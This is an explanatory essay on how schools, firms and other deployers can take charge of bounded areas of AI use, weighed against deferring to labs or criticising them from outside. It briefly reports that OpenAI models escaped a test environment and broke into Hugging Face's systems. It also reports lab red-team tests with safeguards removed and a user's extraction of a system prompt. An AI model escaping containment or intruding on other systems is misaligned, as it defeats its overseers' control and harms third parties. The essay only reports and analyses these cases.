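# How individuals and organisations can choose a bounded area of AI to shape

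## What does it mean to choose a bounded area of AI to shape?

A handful of companies, usually called AI labs, train the most capable general artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The systems they train are called models, and they learn from very large amounts of data to answer questions, write text or computer code, and carry out tasks. Almost everyone uses models through products, in schools or workplaces with their own routines and rules, alongside colleagues who know a lot or a little about what the models can do.

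A bounded area is a part of AI use with clear limits, which someone has the authority to change and whose results they can observe. Choosing one means taking charge of that part and accepting that others will control most of the rest. Deployers can make this choice because they decide much of what a model does and for whom, even though they had no say in how the lab trained it. A deployer is anyone who uses a model for their own purposes or for their own users, and can be a hospital, law firm, school or one-person software business.

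### From the lab to the pupil

A school's homework assistant is a convenient example because it involves almost every kind of decision. Suppose a fourteen-year-old is stuck on an algebra problem and asks the assistant for the answer. What happens next depends on decisions at five steps.

| Step | A decision about the homework assistant | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether it will obey an instruction to hold back the answer | The AI lab |
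| Product surface | Whether hints or full solutions are the default | The lab, or a supplier that builds on the lab's model |
| Workflow | Whether pupils try the problem before they open the assistant | The teacher or head of department |
| Policy | Which products pupils may use, and for what | The school, its district or the government |
| Team skill set | Whether teachers can spot a wrong or borrowed answer | Teachers, and whoever trains them |

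The lab that builds a model sets the outer limits on how others can shape it. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company ranks instructions. At the top are hard rules that neither deployers nor users can override. These mostly forbid conduct that could contribute to catastrophe, cause direct physical harm or break the law, and further safeguards apply to users under 18. Below them are defaults, such as tone, depth and format, which apply unless someone asks for something else. A school therefore cannot override a hard rule, but it can ask for hints in place of answers. The Spec is partly a target, since OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully match it, and the company adds that it describes "the model, not the entire product".

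Most of what the pupil notices comes from the product surface, the part of a product that users meet: its instructions, default settings, screens, warnings and limits. The easiest way to change it is through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model before the user types anything. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes how the company built its own homework helper this way, without training a new model. It worked with teachers, scientists and pedagogy experts to write instructions that lead ChatGPT to ask guiding questions where it would otherwise give a solution. In *OpenAI: Introducing study mode*, Simon Willison (2025) tried several ways of getting ChatGPT to reveal those instructions, got the same text each time and concluded that it was probably genuine. A supplier or a patient teacher could write something similar. OpenAI accepted some inconsistent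 behaviour and mistakes so that it could revise the instructions quickly, and it planned to train study mode's behaviour into its main models later. Students could also switch study mode off mid-conversation.

A year later OpenAI went further and changed the default for a whole age group. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version that the company automatically gives to any user who reports being 13 to 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18. This version can redirect teenagers to study mode when they seem to want a shortcut through an assignment, and parents can set hours when study mode is on by default. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* (2026) puts ChatGPT's users at 1.2 billion, so a default like this affects far more homework than any one school's rules. In Weldon's *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for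 Teens* (2026), Laura Yeager, an elementary school principal in Oklahoma, asked for a study guide to *Of Mice and Men* and got questions about the characters and the meaning of events. A student in Alabama liked the step-by-step teaching but found that ChatGPT drifted from the style she had asked for as a conversation grew longer.

Many schools will buy a homework assistant from a specialist supplier, and the government may then set expectations for the product surface too. England's Department for Education, in *Generative AI: product safety standards* (2026), expects such products to begin with hints or partial steps and to show a full solution only after the learner has made a genuine attempt. It also expects friction, or a teacher's approval, before a pupil can switch from a coaching mode to one where full solutions are easier to get. Only a company further up the supply chain can meet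 some of the standards, but the department still holds the supplier that deals with the school responsible for ensuring they are met.

A workflow is the order of steps in a piece of work, including who or what does each step and who checks it. Here the teacher has most of the say. She can ask for a first attempt on paper, allow the assistant only for corrections, or move the exercise into the lesson and do without the assistant. OpenAI writes that educators should stay in control of AI in classrooms. Yeager told Weldon that she would not use the teen version in class if she were still teaching, and that pupils who want a shortcut have plenty of other AI programs to turn to. These alternatives seriously limit what a school can achieve by changing one product's settings, but they matter much less when pupils do an exercise by hand in front of a teacher.

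Policy covers the rules, contract terms and purchasing conditions that govern how an organisation uses AI. Schools and districts can set these but often don't. *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that four in five US students use AI for schoolwork while half of schools have no policy on it. PACE, a California education policy group, interviewed school districts for its brief *When AI Use Outpaces District Strategy* and found that individual use often runs ahead of coordinated policy and support. By contrast, *Survey: Most Parents Want Students to Use AI in School* (Rubin, 2026) mentions recent bans in New York City and Los Angeles that some parent groups had pushed for.

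The last step is the team skill set, which is what team members can do with AI, without it, and when checking its work. GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) cites a Center for Democracy & Technology survey in which 85 percent of teachers had used AI in the 2024–25 school year, but only about half had received any training or information about it from someone at their school. In November 2026 Rubin reported that four in ten teachers had received no training. Some of the existing training comes from the companies at the top of the chain. *Educators Feel Confident They Can Teach About AI. What Do Parents Think?* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports that the American Federation of Teachers, a union, has joined with major AI developers to train 400,000 teachers.

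So the steps are less separate than the table suggests, and a lab's decision can disrupt arrangements many steps below it. In October 2026, THE Journal's *OpenAI Getting Rid of Custom GPTs and Moving to Plugin Architecture* (2026) reported that OpenAI would retire Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users had set up with their own instructions, and move the workflows around them to a new plugin system. A teacher who had built a homework helper as a Custom GPT now faced having to move it because of OpenAI's decision.

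### Three tests of a bounded area

A person could more realistically take on "how Year 9 pupils at this school use the assistant for maths homework this term" than "AI in education", which is too broad for anyone to take charge of. The narrower area is limited to particular people, one task and a set period. With these limits, the person in charge knows what to leave alone, which is useful in a school with dozens of AI tools.

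The area also needs someone with decision authority, the recognised power to make, stop or reverse a change. A head of maths normally has that power over the department's homework, but not over what ChatGPT does on a pupil's phone at home, however much that affects her results. Authority can also be partial. If the district has signed a three-year contract for the assistant, she may be free to start using it but unable to stop, which it would be better to know beforehand.

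Finally, the person in charge has to be able to see results soon enough to act on them. "Whether these pupils grow into independent thinkers" does not meet this condition. The English standards help a little, since the Department for Education expects products to give teachers data on how often learners ask the system to do their thinking for them and how long each learner uses it. But those data cover only one product. A pupil who stops asking the school's assistant for answers may have learned some algebra or may be using another chatbot. A short test taken without any assistant would come closer to measuring what the teacher wants to know.

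An area that passes all three tests is manageable, but it may still be unimportant. For example, the choice of accent colour in a homework app would pass. What makes an area worth the effort is a separate question.

### Three stances towards AI

People outside the labs can respond to decisions about AI in roughly three ways. They can defer to the labs because the labs seem better placed to decide. They can criticise a system and press whoever controls it to change it, without helping to build or run it. Or they can take responsibility for one area themselves.

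*ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (Klein, 2026) covers researchers who found that ChatGPT for Teens failed to report unsafe interactions to parents in a timely manner. Only OpenAI can fix those alerts, so it makes sense to press OpenAI about them. A head teacher might reasonably sign a letter about the alerts while trusting the lab's judgement on how to train a model safely and running her own trial of homework rules. She can take a different stance on each decision, and the arguments for deference and for criticism are sometimes strong enough that no one should expect the third stance to be the best choice for every decision.

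Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, gave an early statement of that third stance in *Catastrophe / Eucatastrophe*, a May 2023 essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing. Mollick thought the danger of runaway AI was worth discussing, but he objected that talk of apocalypse "robs most of us of agency" by suggesting that a few dozen executives and officials will decide everything. He argued that managers were already deciding whether to turn time savings into layoffs or into more ambitious work, and that teachers were deciding what should replace the homework essay. If they waited, he warned, others would make those choices for them. "Eucatastrophe" is J. R. R. Tolkien's term for a sudden happy turn in a story, and Mollick hoped for many small, local ones.

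Mollick reworked the essay for Time in 2024 under the title *We're Focusing on the Wrong Kind of AI Apocalypse*. He dropped Tolkien and the questions for teachers, and warned instead of "many little apocalypses" as AI disrupts jobs and workplaces one by one. Neither version gives an example of a manager's or teacher's choice changing the outcome. Mollick also doesn't discuss bounded areas, and a question like how to reorganise work is much too wide to pass the tests above. A commenter on the 2023 essay raised a harder objection, asking whether competitive costs would determine how many people AI replaced more than any employer's policy would. If so, a manager may have formal authority but little room to use it.

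*AI@Work: Stop blaming AI and start deciding*, an essay Microsoft published in March 2026, argues that a few companies determine what models can do, while people inside organisations determine how the technology reshapes work. Its example is a data scientist on the author's own team, whose job might have shrunk to supervising AI-written reports. He used AI agents to look for patterns and test assumptions, his managers valued the result, and his role grew. The essay acknowledges that "agency isn't evenly distributed": leaders control the policies, systems and incentives, and AI tends to amplify whatever an organisation already rewards. This is hard to reconcile with its other claim, that every employee can redesign their own job. Microsoft also sells the tools in question, including the Copilot assistants in its Office programs, so it has an interest in customers adopting them and then looking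 to their own management when the results disappoint. The argument may still be right, but one success story from inside the company is weak evidence for it.

### What organisations do with the same tool

If deployers' decisions matter, we should expect organisations with the same tool to use it differently. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. It studies records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that organisations buy and administer centrally. To compare workers, it uses 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations, measured six months after each organisation adopted the product. To compare tasks, it uses an automated classifier to sort 8.7 million messages from 973 of those organisations into 60 kinds of work.

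Among US public companies, the median adopter of the product had revenue of about $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, compared with $210 million and 424 for the median non-adopter. However, larger adopters used it less per employee. Use also increased after adoption, with output roughly quadrupling by March 2026 in firms that had adopted by June 2025.

Inside firms, AI use spread beyond technical staff. Managers and directors made up about 24% of weekly active users at the average firm, while engineers and other technical practitioners made up about 11%. Early-career workers and trainees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user in the same firm, and executives sent fewer than average. More than half of active users did some documentation or technical writing in a given week. Financial and tax work was much more common in finance and insurance than elsewhere.

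Chatterji and colleagues conclude that access to the same system does not lead to uniform use. Their figures support this, but two of their other findings qualify it. First, industries differ less when the researchers count messages instead of people who tried a task, because most messages in every industry go to the same few activities, chiefly writing, technical work and communication. Second, in early 2026 use accelerated at the same time in every group of firms, regardless of when they had adopted it. The researchers attribute this to developments that affected customers broadly. A change by OpenAI could explain it, though they do not identify one. In that case, OpenAI's decision would have increased use across all the groups at once.

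The records also leave out personal accounts, rival products and tools that firms built for themselves. Job titles are incomplete, and without headcounts for each role, nobody can calculate what share of a firm's engineers or accountants used the product. The researchers did not measure work quality, productivity or changes in routine. All five were OpenAI employees or paid contractors.

The larger difficulty for anyone choosing an area is that a difference in use may not result from anyone's decision. Insurers, for example, ask more financial questions because of the business they are in. A firm whose trainees rely heavily on ChatGPT may have encouraged them to, or may simply give them more drafting to do, and researchers cannot tell which from usage records. To isolate the effect of a decision, researchers run a randomised trial. They randomly assign people, classes or whole firms either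 to receive a change or to carry on without it, then measure the same outcome in both groups. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average at the start, so a difference at the end that is too large to be explained by luck is evidence that the change caused it.

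## Should decisions about AI be left to the labs?

A head of maths considering a trial of her own homework rules could fairly ask whether it is worth her time when she has thirty exercise books to mark and OpenAI has teams studying how its models behave. The labs are better placed than she is to make some decisions.

### What labs can do that deployers can't

Labs can run tests that their customers can't. Before launching Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in 2026, Anthropic checked whether its models could plan and carry out an influence operation, a coordinated attempt to manipulate public opinion, without a person prompting each step. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), its latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards and training in place. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure raw ability, the two new models completed more than half the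 tasks. A newspaper or hospital that pays for access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, cannot remove those safeguards, so it could not have run the second test.

Labs also see patterns across far more conversations than any one deployer. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51% of US conversations in Claude.ai, the company's consumer app, were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01% users asked Claude whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share about elections or voting passed 5% on Election Day. People were also much more likely to want help choosing in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. A county library with its own voting chatbot might see too few conversations to notice that pattern.

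When a lab finds a fault, it can often fix it once for everybody. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how the company connected ChatGPT to data from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organisation that compiles voting rules with state and local officials and monitors them for changes. This gave ChatGPT's US users access to registration deadlines and polling places in multiple languages. If thousands of libraries and newspapers had each tried to do this for their own chatbots, they would have repeated the same work, and some would have done it badly.

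Local fixes can also become obsolete. A teacher might spend a weekend writing instructions that get a model to give hints, only for the next model to do it unprompted, as OpenAI intends with study mode. Labs know more than anyone about what is coming because they have unreleased models. In his essay *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, drew on internal results and expected that the current speed of progress could continue until AI systems increasingly drive their own development. A school about to sign a three-year contract has no such results. The teacher's weekend was still worthwhile if her pupils got a term of better homework from it. The strength of this argument for leaving decisions to the labs therefore depends on how soon their fixes will arrive, which they often don't say.

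Deferring to the labs makes most sense for the gravest risks. Dario Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and has an interest in people trusting developers, but this point is hard to dispute. A school's homework policy, for example, will not make a model safer in this respect. Amodei also says that the risks depend on "the societies that govern it", so he is not asking for complete deference.

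### What the labs' rules leave open

The rules that labs publish for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, are the clearest example of a decision made by the lab itself. The two companies have made similar choices about politics. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default, with the user in control, and Anthropic trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. It seems better for a lab to set such a default than for every deployer to start from nothing, if only because most deployers would never set one.

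Both sets of rules, however, leave some decisions to deployers. Anthropic's constitution calls deployers operators and asks Claude to follow their instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them, even an unstated one. A debating app can therefore ask for one-sided arguments. Operators can't override some protections for users. For example, Claude should tell users when it can't help with something, so that they can look elsewhere.

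OpenAI's usage policies work in a similar way. They prohibit political campaigns from using its products to create or distribute campaign messages at scale, but they allow internal briefings, translation and administrative work. The campaign decides whether someone who speaks the language checks the translation. A lab's general rules also can't settle whether a particular clinic should have a chatbot, which documents it should draw on, or who answers the phone when it gets something wrong. Even people who want to defer to the labs on everything have to make these decisions themselves.

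### What labs don't know

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument for leaving decisions with people on the spot. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued against central economic planning because much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". This knowledge is scattered among many people, and statistics can't convey it to a planner. A head of maths has a lot of it. She knows that her Year 9 pupils learned to solve equations by a method the assistant never uses, and that half of them do their homework on the bus.

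But Hayek also thought that people on the spot need to know something about the wider economy, and that they can easily learn what they need from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise without having to know why. A teacher has no comparable signal when the model behind her homework assistant changes, so her local knowledge is a good reason for her to decide only if she can also find out what the lab has done.

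Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the point more precise in a 1994 paper on what he called "sticky information". The stickiness of a piece of information is the cost of moving it to a particular place in a form that someone there can use. If one side holds all the sticky information, problem-solving tends to happen there. If both sides hold some, they can pass the problem back and forth or split it into parts that each can solve with what it already knows.

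With AI, the lab and the user usually each have knowledge that is hard to transfer. The lab knows how it trained a model, and a teacher knows her class. A system prompt is an easy way to split the problem between them, since the teacher can describe what she wants in ordinary English without knowing anything about training. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, divided the work in a similar way when it built a clinical tool on an OpenAI model.

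Models are arguably making information less sticky. The teacher can now upload her whole scheme of work in seconds, and a future assistant might learn the rest by sitting in on lessons. This weakens the argument where she can write the information down. It weakens it less where she has never put what she knows into words, or where the information is about a child's home life and she should not share it with a software company.

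Local circumstances also affect what counts as harm. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, object to treating risk as a property of the model, because responsibility for managing it then falls to the labs and the technical experts who evaluate their systems. They discuss an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Early accounts focused on the models, although an independent investigation described several human design decisions that had contributed. This example involves a lab's own choices, so it supports scrutiny of labs more directly than it supports decisions by deployers. But the same reasoning applies to a hospital, where a wrong drug dose in a chatbot's answer is much more dangerous if nobody on the ward checks it.

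### What labs want, and how fast they are going

Even a lab that knew everything about a school might not share its goals. Labs earn money when people use their models, whereas a good maths teacher hopes her pupils will eventually need less help. Labs do have commercial reasons to be careful, since embarrassing mistakes can drive customers away. But those reasons are much weaker for a problem with one textbook's notation than for faults that affect many people and attract attention.

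In September 2026 leading figures at two labs expressed worries about their own industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models' capabilities, and that a commercial "race to the bottom" could worsen the risks. He proposed three steps. In the first, Anthropic would act on its own, giving outside evaluators continuing access much like that of employees. The second, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, would need coordination among companies in democratic countries and, in part, government support. The third would need agreement with authoritarian governments. About a week earlier Pachocki had written in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" but that "broader interventions are required". Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*,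 paraphrased this as OpenAI being unable to do it alone.

The lab leaders' position is that restraint by one company would not be enough, which is a problem for anyone who wants to leave the matter to the companies. Neither man said that a lab cannot slow down by itself, and Pachocki promised some restraint regardless of what others do. Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that one lab could usefully stop its research on capabilities, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume if nobody followed.

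Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed Amodei's warning about commercial incentives and asked why the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Amodei's own company, Anthropic, was winning the race Amodei deplored and was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk had responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. Karpf's argument, like Amodei's, supports regulation, but it doesn't give a deployer any power over the pace of training. It is harder to say whether local action can reduce the risks from the most advanced models.

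Deployers' interests can also conflict with users' interests. An airline, for example, saves money when a customer fails to get a refund.

### Who answers for mistakes

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduced rate up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but linked to a page with a rule that Air Canada would not give the discount after travel. The airline refused Moffatt's claim. Air Canada in effect suggested to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) the tribunal rejected this, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

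This was a small claim about a chatbot that predated ChatGPT, and the ruling does not bind other courts. Even so, Air Canada, the company the customer had dealt with, had to pay. A deployer may be able to recover money from its supplier afterwards in a separate dispute, if the contract allows it.

The European Union's AI Act gives deployers duties they cannot leave to a lab. The heaviest apply to uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or evaluating what students have learned. Under Article 26, a deployer must follow the supplier's instructions for use and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. Employers must tell workers before using such a system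 on them. A homework assistant probably counts as high-risk if it assesses pupils and uses the results to steer their learning, but probably not if it only gives hints.

Under Article 25, a deployer that repurposes a general chatbot for a high-risk use, such as ranking job applicants, can become the system's "provider" in law and take on a provider's much longer list of duties.

The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses like hiring and education, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. A separate requirement to promote AI literacy among staff took effect in February 2025. Since August 2026, deployers have had to disclose deepfakes. They have also had to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of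 public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

### What a deployer inherits: the voting test

If deployers are responsible for what their products do, they need to know which of the lab's safeguards they are getting. A test of chatbots before the November 2026 US midterms shows how hard this can be to find out. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported the results for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which commissioned the research from Dewey Digital. The researchers asked seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, common questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

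In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Error rates varied more by product than by question. Claude's voting answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. The products gave a refusal, an error or no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish and 14% of the same questions in English.

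Anthropic told NPR, for *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the company's developer interface. Software companies and other deployers use this interface to build their own products on Claude, so Claude may lack protections in those products that it has in Anthropic's own app.

Anthropic's April description of its safeguards explains how this could happen. The safeguards are in several places, only some of which are in the model.

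| Safeguard | Where Anthropic put it | What a deployer on the developer interface gets |
|---|---|---|
| Even treatment of political views | Training, plus the system prompt on Claude.ai | The trained part; it must write its own prompt |
| Banner that directs voters to TurboVote, Democracy Works' voter guide | The screens of Claude.ai | Nothing, unless it builds something similar |
| Current facts | Web search, when enabled | Current facts only if it turns search on |
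| Ban on deceiving voters | Usage Policy | A rule that it has to follow |

Anthropic has explained that it does not train its models often enough to provide real-time election information, so it uses the banner to redirect people to an up-to-date source. A deployer who builds a voting assistant on Claude therefore gets a model with the same limitation, but without the banner.

Missing safeguards may not account for the errors, though. The nonprofit told NPR that it had got similar results on Claude's web interface. If so, people using Anthropic's own app were also getting poor answers. Other tests make this plausible. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports a Washington Post test in which six chatbots produced more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT invented a Senate race in Missouri, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming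 as candidates for federal office. Both labs had publicised partnerships for trusted election information, but these did not prevent significant errors. Earlier, in September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) covered a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated.

Anthropic's own tests had looked reassuring, but they did not measure whether the answers were right. In April its models chose to search the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms, and they responded appropriately to at least 99.8% of 600 prompts that tested compliance with its election policy. A model can search the web and comply with the policy but still give an outdated deadline or the wrong polling day.

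A deployer can reasonably assume that it inherits the behaviour the lab trained into the model and the obligation to follow the lab's policies. It should not assume that it gets anything else a user sees in the lab's own app, and it should check even the trained behaviour when the model changes. For a voting assistant, someone could write fifty questions with known answers, in each language that local voters use, and test the finished product on them. If the answers are poor, the deployer need not wait for the lab. In *AI Developers*, Democracy Works offers its voting data directly to developers. Its *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* explains that some platforms use the data to answer voters' questions, while others use it to send voters to a trusted site. A small library should probably send voters to the site.

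### How to divide the decisions

How much to defer to the labs depends on the decision, since neither complete deference nor complete independence makes sense. It helps to ask who has the information to decide well, who has an incentive to get it right, who has the authority to make the change, and who is liable if it goes wrong.

The lab should mostly decide whether a model helps with biological weapons, with governments supplying the incentive where the market does not. The county should mostly decide what voting information appears on its website, because its officials know the polling places, want residents to find them, control the site and will get the complaints if the information is wrong. The lab and the school should share responsibility for a homework assistant. The lab has to make a model that reliably withholds an answer when asked to, and the head of maths can decide when it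 should.

The answers will sometimes point to different people, and the most dangerous case is when an organisation is liable for a system it has no authority over. A school that must answer for an assistant but cannot switch it off should renegotiate the contract or not sign it. Daly (2026) suggests in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* that school boards and public agencies should publish a plain account before signing of what data the system needs, who can use the data and who can suspend the system. The people affected would then have time to question the terms. Writing this account would also show the board whether it was about to accept responsibility for something it could not control.

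Some people have an incentive to get a decision about AI right but no authority to make it. Parents who want faster alerts from ChatGPT for Teens, for example, can't decide how quickly those alerts are sent. If they don't trust OpenAI to decide well, they will have to put pressure on the company.

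## Is criticising the labs from outside enough?

A parent who thinks ChatGPT's alerts arrive too late can complain to OpenAI, talk to a newspaper, write to her representative or join a campaign. Many people who put pressure on the labs like this think it is the most useful thing they can do about AI. Some also think people who take charge of how AI is used in a small area, such as one department's homework, end up helping the industry more than the pupils.

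### Why some people stay outside

Some changes are beyond any single deployer. A head of maths can decide when her pupils use the assistant, but not how fast a lab trains its next model or where it builds a data centre. Campaigners have had some effect on data centres. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, more than 800 community groups in 49 US states are organising against them. Local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A company can still finish a delayed project or move it to another county, so the groups have probably prevented less than these figures suggest. But no school or hospital could have had a similar effect by changing its own use of AI.

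Outsiders also find it easier to be blunt. A school that pilots a supplier's product may get free licences and a friendly contact at the company, and both make it awkward to publish a bad result.

Taking part can also lend approval to something a person thinks should not happen at all. A civil liberties group that opposes police use of face recognition has good reason not to help the police write better instructions for it. If the group helped, the police could tell the public that they had consulted their critics.

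### Wiblin's case for public pressure

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that address large global problems, makes a much more ambitious claim for outsiders. In *Feel powerless about AI risk* (2026), he argues that the general public could collectively have an enormous effect on AI, "probably even larger than that of the AI companies".

Wiblin starts from polls in which large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast. Most of these people don't yet treat it as a top political issue. He expects that if they did, politicians would act for fear of being blamed for a disaster that voters had warned them about. He thinks the US government could then stop a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with little difficulty. Only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence, and they need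 tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations.

Wiblin lists seven projects for people who can't work on the problem full time, and tells readers to pick one and start that week. The first is to talk candidly with friends, family and colleagues about one's worries, since people judge which views are reasonable by listening to those they trust. The second is to speak up on social media. Wiblin believes that someone is paying for bot accounts to make it seem that most people oppose regulation, and that journalists and officials see the posts. The third is to write to, call and visit elected representatives, who take such effort from constituents seriously.

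The step from public opinion to law is the hardest part of this argument. Wiblin himself was cautious after the November midterms. In a piece excerpted alongside 80,000 Hours' *Julian Gewirtz on the AI risks that actually scare Beijing*, he judged that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest driver of the backlash that gave Democrats large gains, but that strong legislation was not yet on the way. Overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of each chamber of Congress. China is a further obstacle. If it did not want to slow down, Wiblin would have the US try persuasion, concessions and threats, with sabotage as a last resort.

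Even if ten million people together can move a government, one more letter changes very little on average, although a small chance of a very large effect can be worth a lot. A teacher with one free evening needs to compare the likely effect of her own letter to her representative, not of the whole campaign, with the effect of fixing her homework rules.

A few people have a much larger effect than average. One is Ishual, who leads the Canadian work of ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risks of superintelligence. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (2026), Ishual reports having personally briefed more than 135 Canadian lawmakers since July 2025, and more than 40 parliamentarians now publicly support the campaign's statement. That is remarkable access for one person, though it took a full-time job and has so far produced endorsements, not a law. *AI safety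 grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) argues that groups like this have far less money than the rest of the AI safety field. If so, an extra volunteer may be unusually useful to them. Gates founded a grassroots group, and so knows the field well but is also naturally sympathetic to it.

### What an audit changed

The best measurement of how outside criticism affects AI products predates ChatGPT. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of commercial software that guessed a person's gender from a photo. They tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. Existing collections of test photos contained few darker-skinned faces, so the researchers built their own from photos of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. All three products did well on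 lighter-skinned men and badly on darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru borrowed a procedure from computer security, where researchers warn a company about a flaw before announcing it. They sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017 with the company names removed. In February 2018 they published it with the names restored, and the New York Times covered it.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out.

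| Company | In the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 → 2018 | Errors on all faces, 2017 → 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% → 17.0% | 12.1% → 4.4% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% → 4.1% | 9.9% → 1.6% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% → 1.5% | 6.2% → 0.5% |
| Amazon | No | not tested → 31.4% | not tested → 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | not tested → 22.5% | not tested → 6.6% |

IBM released a new version in 66 days, and Microsoft and Megvii each took about 190. The companies could not have trained their software on the test photographs, because the researchers had not shared them.

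It is harder to show that the audit caused the improvement. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. The three audited companies might also have released better versions anyway. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates, so it likely at least affected their priorities. Naming several competitors at once probably helped, since none would want to be the only one that hadn't fixed the problem. Kairos had responded publicly to the audit and seemed to take it seriously, yet it still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women.

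The companies fixed what the auditors had measured, which was a narrow task. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different one, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. IBM's attempt to collect more varied training data caused a new problem, because it used Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to be in a face recognition dataset.

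Many campaigners wanted the police to stop using face recognition, not to use a more accurate version, and civil rights groups cited the audit in letters demanding that they stop. In June 2020, after large protests over racial injustice, IBM left the market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. An organisation that had spent those two years helping a police force use the software well would have found it harder to demand that the police give it up.

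### Pressure on chatbots

More recent cases lack a before-and-after test like this one, but the companies' decisions are public. In October 2025 Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with them. This was a large concession for a company with many teenage users. Families had sued the company over harm to their children, including a boy's suicide, and the first lawsuit over a death had come about a year before the announcement. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators when it announced the change.

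Protests by ChatGPT users persuaded OpenAI to restore a model, but didn't stop the company from removing it again six months later. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which many people liked for its warmth. Users protested, some threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but OpenAI removed it in February.

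The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity, since people on the free version could not choose it. Even so, OpenAI had fewer customers to lose by then. It also faced critics on the other side, including several families whose lawsuits blamed GPT-4o for encouraging delusions or suicide. The phrase "outside pressure" can mislead, because outsiders often want opposite things and the company chooses among them.

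### When complaint works

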